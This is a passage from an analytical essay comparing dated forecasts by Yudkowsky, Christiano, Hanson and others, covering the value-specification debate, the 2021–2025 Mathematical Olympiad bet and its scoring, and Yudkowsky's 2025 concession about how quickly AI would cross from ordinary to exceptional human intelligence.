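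Hanson instead objected that even a very abstract procedure for choosing values would express what Yudkowsky himself loved, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war. Yudkowsky compared his plan to dividing a pie fairly, which he thought was morally different from taking all of it. They were arguing about who may choose an AI's values, so Hanson had no reason to ask whether a machine that could report ordinary people's values would help.

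In the same post, Yudkowsky expected an AI to learn from "a huge pool of e-data". This fits his later statement that he always expected a superintelligence to understand people, though the 2008 remark wasn't about human values in particular. Elsewhere in the post he said that values are hard to specify, but he didn't address how much a function like Barnett's would help.

### The 2021 conversations

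Shah and Soares discussed the subject more directly in the Shah and Yudkowsky conversation, where they argued over whether training would connect an AGI's goals to the human concepts it understood. They were already distinguishing what an AI knows from what it pursues more than a year before GPT-4.

Yudkowsky warned Shah, who disagreed with him, against copying human raters' judgment, mistakes included. This is very close to the later reply that GPT-4's judgment isn't good enough to optimise. MIRI published the log of their conversation in March 2022, before GPT-4 was released, so Yudkowsky did not invent the point to explain away GPT-4. But GPT-3 already existed, so the log is not evidence that he held this view before language models.

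The records do show one change in Yudkowsky's goal. In 2008 he wanted to give an AI the reflective values of all humanity. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he sought only an AI that could carry out a pivotal act and accept correction. That plan depends much less on a full specification of human values. Someone who read only the 2008 debate could reasonably conclude that MIRI had moved away from the problem on which GPT-4 made progress. However, the move came before GPT-4, and Barnett's own quotations from Arbital show Yudkowsky recommending limited tasks several years earlier.

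Neither record settles the dispute. The 2021 conversations support Yudkowsky's claim that he did not invent his answer in 2023, and the 2008 debate supports Barnett's claim that MIRI had presented specification as a separate problem. To settle it, someone would have had to ask Yudkowsky before GPT-3 what he would conclude if a machine could judge outcomes as well as an ordinary person but was far from superintelligent.

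### Why the older claims are hard to check

Barnett had to assemble MIRI's position from essays, talks, a paper and wiki pages written over about ten years. The terms varied among "value identification", "value specification", "value learning" and, later, "outer alignment". Bensinger found that Arbital's page on the "value identification problem" was only three sentences long and did not make clear whether the problem concerned an AI's beliefs or its goals. Barnett also relied on another page that he had to assume Yudkowsky wrote. Bensinger wrote "The genie knows, but doesn't care" in 2013, before he worked at MIRI, and he agreed with Barnett that the essay does not explicitly make the point people now cite it for.

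Readers therefore have to decide which author speaks for MIRI and whether two terms mean the same thing before they can compare anything with GPT-4. They also have to allow for simplification in introductory talks, which can give a misleading impression of what the speaker considers hardest. Soares said he had generally begun with the fragility of values, roughly the idea that getting them slightly wrong can be disastrous, because this was the first step for most audiences. He brought in the idea of specifying values indirectly later in his argument.

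An opponent can ask at the time which view is being criticised. Bill Hibbard had proposed in 2001 that designers hard-wire superintelligent machines to recognise expressions of human happiness and treat them as values. When Yudkowsky criticised this in a draft chapter, Hibbard wrote to him with three objections. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 in an email headed *Re: Two draft papers* (Yudkowsky 2006), explaining that he had singled Hibbard out because Hibbard had published a mistake that many AI researchers made. The date, the proposal and the person objecting are all clear, so a reader can tell which view Yudkowsky was attacking.

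Even the 2023 dispute is becoming harder to follow. Barnett added a clarifying paragraph to his post after publishing it, though he said the version the three had answered already made the same point. A year later, he wrote that his language had been careless and restated his main idea, which was that people around 2015 had expected a general AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to extremes, while language models usually do what their users mean. This restatement is about how AI acts, which his original post had tried to keep separate from how well people can specify what they want.

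## 2021 to 2025: the Mathematical Olympiad bet and other dated forecasts

In autumn 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction they disagreed on that would be settled before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. The only good one they found was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano also answered a few questions about 2024, and later offered odds on very fast economic growth before 2045.

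### The search for a disagreement

In the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano began on 14 September by offering to put bets about 2025 on the record. They tried to find a bet about Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. Christiano guessed that its income would quickly reach some figure below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years, or if it leapt ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. If Christiano made a specific forecast, Yudkowsky thought he might bet on "literally anything else but that". Christiano wanted a number to bet over or under, because he didn't expect to be more surprised than Yudkowsky if Codex earned little.

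A week later Christiano offered bets on the economic value of language models, benchmark scores, robotics, wages and the price of computing power, and said Yudkowsky could name any other topic. Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet because he would forecast most of these the same way as Christiano, by extending the trend or asking a good forecaster. He expected some trends to break sharply upward but could not say which. "I don't think I know numbers," he wrote in the log by Christiano and colleagues.

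Ajeya Cotra found this hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's other views. He had bet the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would wipe out humanity by 2030, and she thought that anyone who differed so much from other forecasters about 2030 should also differ from them about something earlier. She suggested a bet that AI would beat the trend on MATH, a benchmark of school competition problems, or on six such benchmarks if one was too noisy. Yudkowsky replied that he would first need to know that Christiano's forecast differed from his own default forecast.

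AI beat the trend on the MATH benchmark. Professional forecasters had expected the best system to score about 13% in June 2022, but Google's Minerva scored 50%. Yudkowsky passed up a bet that looks good in hindsight, though nobody can say who would have won, because Christiano never gave a figure.

Yudkowsky was more interested in a portfolio of predictions. If Christiano made many narrow ones, Yudkowsky could bet that more of them would fail than Christiano expected, without having to know which. Such a bet could have worked. Forecasters often score these results in bits, where one bit means that one person gave the actual outcome twice the probability the other did. Suppose Christiano had named ten ranges and given each an 80% chance of containing the true value, and Yudkowsky had given each 60%. Christiano would gain log₂(0.8/0.6), or about 0.42 bit, for each range that contained the true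 value, and Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.4/0.2), or 1 bit, for each that didn't. If eight ranges contained the true value, Christiano would finish about 1.3 bits ahead. If only six did, Yudkowsky would finish about 1.5 bits ahead.

Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky drew up the list. Christiano kept asking Yudkowsky to choose a subject, and Yudkowsky kept asking Christiano for something more distinctive than a trend line. Christiano had the better complaint, because he had offered about ten quantities and Yudkowsky was the one claiming that past events had favoured his own view.

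### How they arrived at 8% and 16%

The Olympiad is the leading mathematics contest for school students. Contestants get six problems over two days, with four and a half hours each day, and each problem is worth seven points. The score needed for gold changes from year to year.

The bet came out of a comment thread in late 2021. Yudkowsky wrote that he would not be surprised by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and an Olympiad gold for AI in 2024. A reader pointed out that Metaculus gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky answered that his probability was at least 16%, but that he would have to look into it before saying how much higher. He therefore reached his figure by doubling the Metaculus forecast and did not derive it from his theory of intelligence.

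Christiano, who had competed in the 2008 Olympiad, first gave an AI a 4% chance of winning gold. He then went through ten past contests and imagined how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do. He thought it would probably miss gold in four of the years, would find it tough but possible in another four, and could plausibly win it in two. He had underestimated how often four complete solutions were enough for gold. He raised his forecast for gold to 8% and kept 4% for solving the hardest problem of the year, which he considered harder.

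In February 2022, Christiano stated the final terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The gold bet was on whether an AI would win gold in any of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. He invited Yudkowsky to revise his figure of "at least 16%" or to bet on the hardest problem as well. Yudkowsky did neither, so Christiano treated the figure as exactly 16%.

Christiano needed a rule for picking the hardest problem without seeing the exam. He chose problem 6, but would switch to problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. He chose this rule because he expected machines to solve most geometry and many algebra problems by fairly mechanical means, and thought hard combinatorics problems often need an idea specific to that problem.

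Readers disagreed about whether he had set the two probabilities sensibly. One thought an AI was *more* likely to solve the hardest problem than to win gold, since a problem that seems hard might yield to a standard computer method. Another, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, thought the gap between the two probabilities should be much wider. This reader noted that a specialised program might score 35 out of 42 on the 2015 paper without coming close to solving problem 6, which was combinatorics. Two AI systems scored 35 on the 2025 paper and missed problem 6, which was also combinatorics.

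### What would count as a gold medal

Christiano's first statement of the bet left some details open. He filled them in before the 2025 contest in a long comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market on Manifold that tracked the bet.

The developers had to finish the system before 15 July 2025 and could not adjust it after seeing the problems. The system had four and a half hours for each day's problems and had to submit one proof per problem, in ordinary language or a computer-checkable form. It would get no partial credit. People could translate a problem into a formal language, but they could not make it easier or supply the answer. Christiano would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He ruled out taking the best of a hundred separate attempts, though a system could produce many candidate proofs and choose one itself.

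He also tried to clear up a disagreement about the deadline. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical ability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano had meant an AI built before the July contest. Christiano said he would have given about a 10% chance if attempts on the 2025 problems were allowed until December. The difference in deadlines did not end up affecting the outcome.

### The scoring

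The two forecasts give these scores:

log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bit to Christiano if none does

The scores are so unequal because both men thought gold unlikely. Christiano would have learned little from being right about an outcome they both expected. He stood to gain about 0.04 bit on average by his own forecast, and Yudkowsky about 0.05 by his, so neither could have expected this bet alone to settle much.

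Christiano originally wrote that if Yudkowsky won, someone who had given the two equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much. A reader objected that 1.05 times would be more sensible, since neither man had worked very hard on the question. Christiano mostly agreed. He said the bet compared a few hours of thought by each of them, while people wanted to know whose model of AI was right. He moved the sentence to a footnote and added that it would be reasonable not to change the weights much, whoever won.

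### Four problems in 2024, five in 2025

In July 2024, Google DeepMind's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 solved four of the six Olympiad problems and scored 28 points, one short of gold. They took up to three days on some problems, so one more point would not have won the bet.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a language model had solved five problems. Both models solved the same five and scored 35 points, exactly the score needed for gold. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and kept to the contest's time limits. The Olympiad's graders marked Google's proofs, and three former medallists marked OpenAI's. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that the market had resolved to yes and that Christiano had confirmed the result, which meant that Yudkowsky had won the bit.

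| | 2024 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 3 | Combinatorics, not solved | Number theory, solved |
| Problem 6 | Algebra, solved | Combinatorics, not solved |
| "Hardest problem" under Christiano's rule | Problem 3 | Problem 6 |
| Best AI score | 28 | 35 |
| Score needed for gold | 29 | 35 |

No AI solved the "hardest problem" in 2024 or 2025, and none came near it in 2022 or 2023, so the event to which Christiano gave a 4% chance did not happen. The 2024 result depends heavily on his rule for choosing the hardest problem. DeepMind's system solved problem 6 that year, which only five human contestants managed. If Christiano had chosen problem 6 every year, the event would have happened unless the time limit disqualified the system's solution.

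Yudkowsky gave no probability for the hardest problem, so Christiano gets no points for it. If Yudkowsky had said 10%, Christiano would have earned only log₂(0.96/0.90), or about 0.09 bit.

Christiano was right about which problems AI would solve first. He wrote on Manifold that he had thought an AI might manage the easiest problems, geometry and certain kinds of algebra and number theory, but that a language model was very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics. He had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover might get lucky in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough for gold. This nearly happened in 2024, when DeepMind's specialised systems scored 28. The general language models that reached gold in 2025 did so without such a low threshold.

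He blamed the loss partly on his own judgment. He thought he had made the common mistake of overestimating how hard tasks in one's own field are, and that a wish to stay consistent had kept his final figure down. But he added that public progress in AI mathematics had been close to the 90th percentile of what he expected. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, also underestimated progress. In 2021 he predicted that AI would score 30% on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025.

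### How much the gold medal showed

Before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* warned that the colour of the medal would not be the informative part of the result. The author was more interested in whether AI could solve problems that call for creativity, and thought readers would have to look at the individual solutions to find out. The author's follow-up, *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), argues that the exam happened to contain almost no problems of useful difficulty.

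The argument relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. He gave the five problems that the AI systems solved ratings from 5 to 25, which is easy to medium, and rated the one they missed 50. Only one other contest since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower. AI had already solved harder problems than these five. In May 2025, a Google model solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest, and in 2024 AlphaProof solved one rated 40. The results therefore placed the new models somewhere between a level that AI had already reached and one far above it.

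Epoch AI found little creativity in the proofs either. In problem 1, a person can reduce the general case to a small one in a sentence, by noticing that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle. The models needed paragraphs of algebra to do the same. For problem 3, the hardest of the five, they followed the obvious approach that people also use. Epoch did credit the models with becoming more reliable, because each had one chance to submit and produced five long proofs without a gap in the logic.

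This is a good reason not to treat July 2025 as a sudden jump in mathematical ability. It doesn't affect who won the bet, which was about a medal, and AI has since proved theorems far harder than any Olympiad problem. But it does support Christiano's 2022 point that gold is a noisy target. The 2025 models might have missed gold on a paper with two hard problems, and DeepMind's 2024 systems would have won gold instead of silver if the threshold had been one point lower.

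#### Christiano's planned update

Christiano had also written down in advance how he would change his mind. If an AI won gold, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a hard (very abrupt) takeoff from 30% to 50%. These changes would multiply the odds by 2 and about 2.3, respectively. He said he would update somewhat less if AI won in only some of the years and did not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened.

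His planned update on takeoff is surprisingly large, because he said in the same post that the bet had little to do with his reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff. Those reasons apply to valuable fields where many people work, but few people had worked on theorem proving, it was worth little money, and there was almost no trend to extend. A sudden success there would have been compatible with his theory, but he still thought it would suggest that progress depends more on where people choose to put effort than on steadily making models bigger.

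The success came from general language models, the busiest part of the AI industry, which companies were already improving for other purposes, and it followed a near miss a year earlier. This looks less like a surprise from a neglected area than the success Christiano imagined in 2022, so it gives him less reason to shift towards expecting a hard takeoff. It still gives him good reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

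#### What Yudkowsky's win tests

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but he still thought there was an 84% chance that AI would not win gold. Other people did much better. One reader of Christiano's post guessed 30%, and another reported betting the new Manifold market down from 58% to 40%. A forecast of 40% beats Yudkowsky's by 1.3 bits under the scoring rule that put him 1 bit ahead of Christiano. Play-money prices are weak evidence of what anyone believes, and traders complained that the bet would tie up their money for years. Still, these people evidently didn't need a theory of sudden takeoff to expect fast progress in mathematics.

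Another commenter thought that most deep learning researchers would side with Yudkowsky and give a probability well above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy about the bet, and that he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the more unusual opinion. Winning a bet with a fairly common opinion gives little support to the parts of Yudkowsky's view that few people share.

Neither theory of takeoff clearly implies either number. A gradualist who expected heavy investment in reasoning could have said 40%, and someone who expected a sudden leap to superintelligence could have said 3% because the leap might come later. The bet measured how soon each man expected AI to become good at competition mathematics, which happened sooner than Christiano expected.

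### Translation and self-driving cars in 2024

On 4 November 2021, during their argument about EfficientZero, Christiano offered Yudkowsky a median forecast for any question about 2024. Yudkowsky asked whether he would be able to hire an artist who spoke no English and talk with them almost seamlessly through a machine translator.

In the log of his conversation with Yudkowsky, Christiano's median forecast was a real-time translator about as good as a better-than-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He thought it would probably handle speech too, with more delay and at higher cost. He was about right, since OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o interpreting a conversation between an English speaker and an Italian speaker in May 2024 and gave paying customers the new voice mode that autumn.

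Christiano's forecasts about the business of translation were less accurate. He expected Google to have a reasonably large lead, translation to cost about one cent a word, and clumsy software to keep it out of ordinary video calls. By 2024, general-purpose models from OpenAI and Anthropic rivalled Google's translator and could translate for less than a hundredth of the price he had guessed. Google Meet and Microsoft Teams already offered translated captions, though not yet translated speech for most users. Christiano had warned that these forecasts would be easy to beat because he wasn't thinking hard about them.

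Yudkowsky gave no probabilities, but he said GPT-3 seemed to understand what it read well enough that the same knowledge should make very good translation possible, even if nobody yet knew how to extract it. Christiano expected developers to do it in a boring way, by training a big language model and then tuning it on translation. Both were largely right about the technology. Christiano also expected Yudkowsky to be less confident than Christiano himself was about which company would succeed, and on that question the less confident view did better.

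Yudkowsky also asked whether Tesla would solve self-driving cars or lose to Waymo, Google's sister company. Christiano gave Tesla a one-in-three chance of having full self-driving in 2024. If Tesla failed, he gave Waymo a 10% chance of operating in about half of the big American cities.

Tesla did fail, since at the end of 2024 its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system required the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over. Waymo carried the public in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, far fewer than half of the big cities. Christiano had given this combination of outcomes a probability of ⅔ × 0.9, or 60%. The forecast was respectable, but it doesn't favour him over Yudkowsky, who offered no figures of his own.

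### Nvidia and economic growth

Christiano made a worse forecast about Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use. In the September log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, he said that Nvidia was selling chips at about ten times their cost and could not keep doing so as Google and others caught up. He expected its shares to do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI, and he was happy to use the chip manufacturer TSMC for comparison. A similar bet had failed over the previous year, when his shares in other semiconductor companies rose 50% and Nvidia rose 70%, but he liked the bet even more for the coming year.

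Nvidia's shares did fall somewhat further than TSMC's over the following twelve months. After ChatGPT appeared, demand for Nvidia's chips rose sharply. By the end of 2025 its shares had risen roughly eightfold since the conversation, while TSMC's had risen about two and a half times. Nvidia's gross margin also rose, from around 65% of sales to around 75%. Christiano was therefore wrong about the markup, at least for the first four years.

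Yudkowsky had declined to make a counterprediction, but he said that readers should be impressed if Christiano beat the market. By that standard, they should also count Christiano's miss against him. They shouldn't count it as a success for Yudkowsky, since Christiano had warned him that if he made no prediction, he shouldn't later say that reality had proved him right.

In the comments on the Olympiad bet, Yudkowsky explained that he and Christiano had settled on mathematics only after he named three other events that seemed more likely under Christiano's view than under his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, a developer spending $10 trillion to train one model, and the world economy doubling within four years. He had misjudged Christiano's view on the first two. Christiano did not expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought nobody would spend $10 trillion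 on a model until after people had faced the danger from misaligned AI.

They did disagree about the economy. Christiano gave a 25% chance that the world would see four consecutive years of real growth above 10% before 2045. Both men would have to agree that the cause was automation rather than something like recovery from a pandemic. Four years of 10% growth would enlarge the economy by about 46%, much less than the doubling in Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff.

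Yudkowsky would win if the end of the world looked too close to leave time for four such years. Christiano gave the example of a year of 50% growth following one below 10%. He admitted that it was unsatisfying to pay out just before the end, on rather arbitrary conditions. World economic growth has stayed near 3% a year since he made the offer, and the forecast remains open until 2045.

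## 2025: Yudkowsky's concession on the gap between ordinary and exceptional intelligence

For years, Yudkowsky had been drawing a chart that puts a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein almost side by side on a scale of intelligence that runs far beyond both. Not long after AI systems reached gold at the Olympiad in 2025, he admitted that he had underestimated the distance between the two, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He was responding to a post on X that said the biggest lesson of the last few years was that this chart was completely wrong.

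He softened the admission by writing that his peers had made few clear bets against him and that he had won the one they made on this subject, presumably the Olympiad bet with Christiano. He also put the gap at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1. Both models date from 2024, so by that account AI had begun to cross the gap only about a year earlier.

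Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, was glad to see the statement. He wrote in an online discussion that the chart was the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and the people around him being "super wrong" about AI, and that, as far as he knew, they had failed for eight years to reckon with this in public.

Adam Scholl was confused by both men. He had always thought the chart was about how much room there is above human intelligence, and he asked what recent evidence had to do with that. Shlegeris conceded that he had been sloppy. He had taken Yudkowsky to be admitting a mistake about how long, hard or expensive it would be to get from one level to the next. Yudkowsky replied that Shlegeris had nothing to take back. He confirmed that his mistake was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and said he had not been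 talking about the room above human intelligence.

Shlegeris's complaint about silence was slightly too strong. In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky had said that GPT-4 was staying in "a weird, near-human space" for longer than he had pictured. He said he had misjudged this because he had thought mostly about the endpoint, where an AI has every ability, and too little about a stage where it has only some. But he did not connect the remark with the chart.

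### What the chart was about

The chart appears in Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay from May 2008, six months before the debate with Hanson began. Yudkowsky first draws a line without units from the village idiot to Einstein, and calls this a parochial view. He then draws a longer line, also without units, on which the mouse, the chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all sit near the left end, with the two humans almost touching.

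Three different claims can be read into this picture.

One is that the two humans are close in *design*. Yudkowsky says this outright in the essay, calling the distance "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Both men have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and Einstein has at most a few genetic "engine tweaks".

The text also contains Scholl's reading, that there is a great deal of *room above* Einstein. At a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had looked at the chart and said that Einstein should be way off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless, because for him the right side of the scale was for things like a Jupiter Brain, a computer the size of a planet.

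The essay does not contain the claim that Yudkowsky withdrew in 2025, which was about how long AI would take to get from ordinary to exceptional human intelligence. But he mentions in the opening sentence that he drew the graph when lecturing on the Singularity ("the intelligence explosion" in the later book version), so his audiences had some reason to connect it with speed.

Yudkowsky (2006) was more explicit in a book chapter drafted in August 2006. He imagined AI creeping up the scale past mice and chimpanzees, still looking stupid to everyone, and then crossing the gap between the two humans in "one month or some similarly short period". He doubted that exact scenario, mostly because he didn't expect self-improvement to be steady and slow. In December 2008 he defined FOOM as an increase over weeks or hours. He did therefore state a short crossing time in this period, with a hedge, although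 the essay that people cite for it leaves the time open. His 2025 statement contradicts the older expectation, as he openly acknowledged.

Other people understood Yudkowsky to be making a claim about speed. Someone who had worked at MIRI recalled taking him to mean that AI would go from almost no intellectual ability to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. This person thought many of the forecasts from MIRI's circle made no sense otherwise. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* discusses the village idiot and Einstein comparison alongside hard takeoff.

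#### A small gap can take a long time to cross

The readings are not equivalent, because a small difference in design can be hard to find. The right combination for a safe may differ from a wrong one by a single digit and still take a burglar all night to find.

Anna Salamon, a commenter on the 2008 essay, drew a related distinction at the time between the effort needed to design a mind and what that mind can accomplish. She argued that chimpanzees and humans are much further apart in design effort than any two humans are, but that this is less obvious for accomplishments such as new technology. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and agreed that his chart was less obviously right about accomplishments, though he didn't think the two scales would differ as much as his critics supposed.

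He reasoned that people's accomplishments depend heavily on circumstances. He imagined a virus that killed enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation. The next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a McDonald's without the virus. This is a fair point about who becomes a physicist, but it doesn't show that the new physicists would discover as much.

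Language models fit the claim about design fairly well. A participant in the 2025 discussion compared Llama 4, a weaker model of that year, with the village idiot and GPT-5 with Einstein, because the two models had broadly similar architectures and training and differed in various tweaks. The participant also thought Hanson would have been surprised in 2008 by how similar and unspecialised the leading models are. But developers needed years of work to find those tweaks.

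A rapid crossing does not require a small gap, either. The blogger Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) explains takeoff with a made-up IQ scale on which chimpanzees score 30, the village idiot 60 and Einstein 200. The gap between the village idiot and Einstein is nearly five times the gap between the chimpanzee and the village idiot, which reverses the proportions of Yudkowsky's chart. In Alexander's account, takeoff is fast because progress accelerates around the human level, so the spacing matters much less.

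### From GPT-4o to the Riemann hypothesis

In an essay about OpenAI, Alexander had also given an example of a hard takeoff, in which someone has a toy AI as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, and is one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics.

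AI has now helped to prove the Riemann Hypothesis. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found while working with Claude, the company's language model, as Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written checkers had accepted it.

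The proof gives a rough date for the upper end of the crossing. The lower end depends on which model counts as the village idiot. A reader who raised the question in 2023 suggested that GPT-2, from February 2019, was about as clever as a chimpanzee and that GPT-4 was already above the village idiot. The table uses the reader's guess of GPT-2 for the chimpanzee and compares GPT-4 with Yudkowsky's two later candidates for the village idiot.

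| Model in the village idiot's place | Release | Months since GPT-2 | Months until the Riemann proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 49 | 44 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 63 | 30 |
| o1 (first version) | September 2024 | 67 | 26 |

The crossing took more than two years whichever model people pick, so the expectation of weeks or hours was wrong. Alexander's month started at the level of a cow, well below a chimpanzee, and the whole interval from GPT-2 to the proof was 93 months.

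The choice matters more for a weaker claim, that AI would cross the human range much faster than it had approached it. The reader in 2023 thought the chart implied this and worked out that an Einstein-level AI should then arrive within about a year. The approach and the crossing took nearly the same time if GPT-4 counts as the village idiot, but the approach took two and a half times as long as the crossing if o1 does. Yudkowsky's remark that AI reached the village-idiot level only in 2024 therefore helps his chart. He made it after more than a year had passed since GPT-4 without an Einstein-level AI, and he attached no new deadline to it. As a defence of the chart, the remark is ad hoc, though many people in 2023 also thought GPT-4 was less capable than it seemed.

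#### How much the proof shows

A famous proof is an imperfect stand-in for Einstein's level, and Claude had help with this one. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. By contrast, most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI had released in October came from a single prompt. For anyone who thinks the comparison calls for an AI that needs no expert help, the months in the table are minimums.

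The last stage did look sudden. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a research version of Claude had tried and failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result on a related problem. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution. The proof followed about three months later. But a problem like this is either solved or unsolved, so news of a solution will be abrupt even if the ability behind it grows steadily.

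Yudkowsky responded with alarm to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as calling it the one mathematical result people had named in advance as the warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. He noted that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected it in 2035. He thought the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI.

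Alexander's example supports Yudkowsky on the naming. Yudkowsky's own 2021 conversation with Ngo fits less well, because there he was less worried about AI proving hard theorems than about AI doing science. He said nothing about Riemann, so the 2021 record doesn't show whether he would have treated this proof as a warning. He could add the argument about testable work without taking anything back.

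### Why the crossing took years

People who still found the chart convincing had to explain why AI had spent so long within its human range. The explanations in the 2025 discussion differ a good deal in how easily they could be proved wrong.

#### Knowledge in place of intelligence

One participant tentatively suggested that performance depends on both intelligence and knowledge, and that a huge amount of knowledge can make up for modest intelligence. On this account, extra knowledge raises performance more slowly than extra intelligence does, so a model that improves mainly by learning more will take years to pass through the human range. Small changes to a brain could still separate an ordinary person from a genius, as the chart implies, but AI would have improved mainly by gaining knowledge.

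Language models learn from far more text than people do. Someone who hears and reads 30,000 words a day for twenty years takes in about 220 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 50,000 times as much.

Another participant doubted that intelligence can be separated from knowledge in this way. Human infants differ from chimpanzees most clearly in how readily they copy others, and people who master one subject often reason badly about others. The participant added that game-playing programs need so many games partly because nobody has tried hard to reduce the number, since a computer can play against itself with almost no effort. Their networks are also about a hundred times smaller than language models, which are perhaps ten to a hundred times smaller than a brain, and larger networks learn more from the same data.

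The explanation makes two new predictions. Models should fall furthest behind people on tasks where written knowledge is little help and everyone has to learn from a few examples. If someone builds an AI that learns from as little data as a person does, it should pass quickly through the range of human ability. Either prediction could fail, so the explanation is a refinement.

An earlier version of this explanation is also on record, though not in Yudkowsky's writing. Hanson insisted in the 2008 debate that an AI would have to inherit much of what people know. Yudkowsky came closer to this view in 2021 when he remarked on GPT-3's shallow patterns, but he took them as a reason to doubt that such models would get very far. Anyone who defends the chart with this explanation is conceding much of Hanson's argument.

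The Riemann proof partly fits this. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years, which is more than any one person could have at hand. But that knowledge was already in libraries, and finding a proof took more than access to it.

#### A fast climb on human text

Thane Ruthenis blamed the training method. Developers can collect ordinary people's writing by copying the internet, and a model that learns to imitate it soon reaches roughly an ordinary person's level. Text that would teach a model to think like an exceptional person is much harder to collect, so progress beyond that level should become very slow. If so, Yudkowsky had misjudged one method of building AI, and Ruthenis considered that a fairly minor failure.

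A reader had offered much the same idea in 2023, soon after GPT-4 appeared. The reader wrote that learning from people might bring an AI nearly to their level but not past it. Chess and Go programs escape this limit because they can learn from the rules which moves win. The reader also guessed that the missing insight could be almost trivial, such as having the model reflect on its own words, and that the gap would then turn out to be small. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, the following year, so this version of the explanation came before much of the evidence and was partly right.

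Ryan Greenblatt, a colleague of Shlegeris at Redwood Research, disputed the slowdown. He cited measurements of the longest tasks that models can complete, with length defined as the time the tasks take people. That length had grown smoothly since before GPT-4, and somewhat faster afterwards. He thought basically everything was progressing fairly smoothly, and that performance rose steadily with each multiplication of computing power.

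Smooth progress can take years to cross the human range. Suppose the longest task a model can complete doubles every seven months. Going from one-hour tasks to tasks that fill a working month, about 167 hours, takes a little over seven doublings, or more than four years. Greenblatt's account therefore explains why the crossing takes so long without assuming a special obstacle at the human level, and it resembles what Christiano had been predicting since 2018.

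Ruthenis replied that Greenblatt was measuring the wrong thing. A single training run, he argued, takes a network from random settings to roughly human ability within months, while every later advance needs new research by people. In the FOOM scenario, one process goes all the way to superintelligence without stopping for that research. Another participant thought the two men agreed about the facts but were judging suddenness over different periods.

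The reply saves the explanation but weakens the evidence for it. GPT-2's training run also took it quickly from random settings to its final level and then stopped, and nobody thinks that level was special. If every run climbs quickly and then stops, the pattern can't show that human text holds AI near human ability. The claim worth testing is still the original one, that successive models should improve more slowly once they pass ordinary people.

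Progress in mathematics counts against that claim. AI went from gold in a school competition to the Riemann proof in sixteen months. But computers can check answers in mathematics, as they can in chess and Go, so the 2023 version of the explanation allows for fast progress there. Ruthenis's version allows for less, because he considered this kind of training less efficient and less general than learning from human text. The natural next test is whether AI advances much more slowly in work that computers can't check.

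#### Uneven abilities

Chess suggests another reason for a slow crossing, and the evidence was already available when Yudkowsky drew the chart. A participant in the 2023 discussion recalled that a program played at expert level in a tournament in 1978. It took another nineteen years for a program to beat the world champion.

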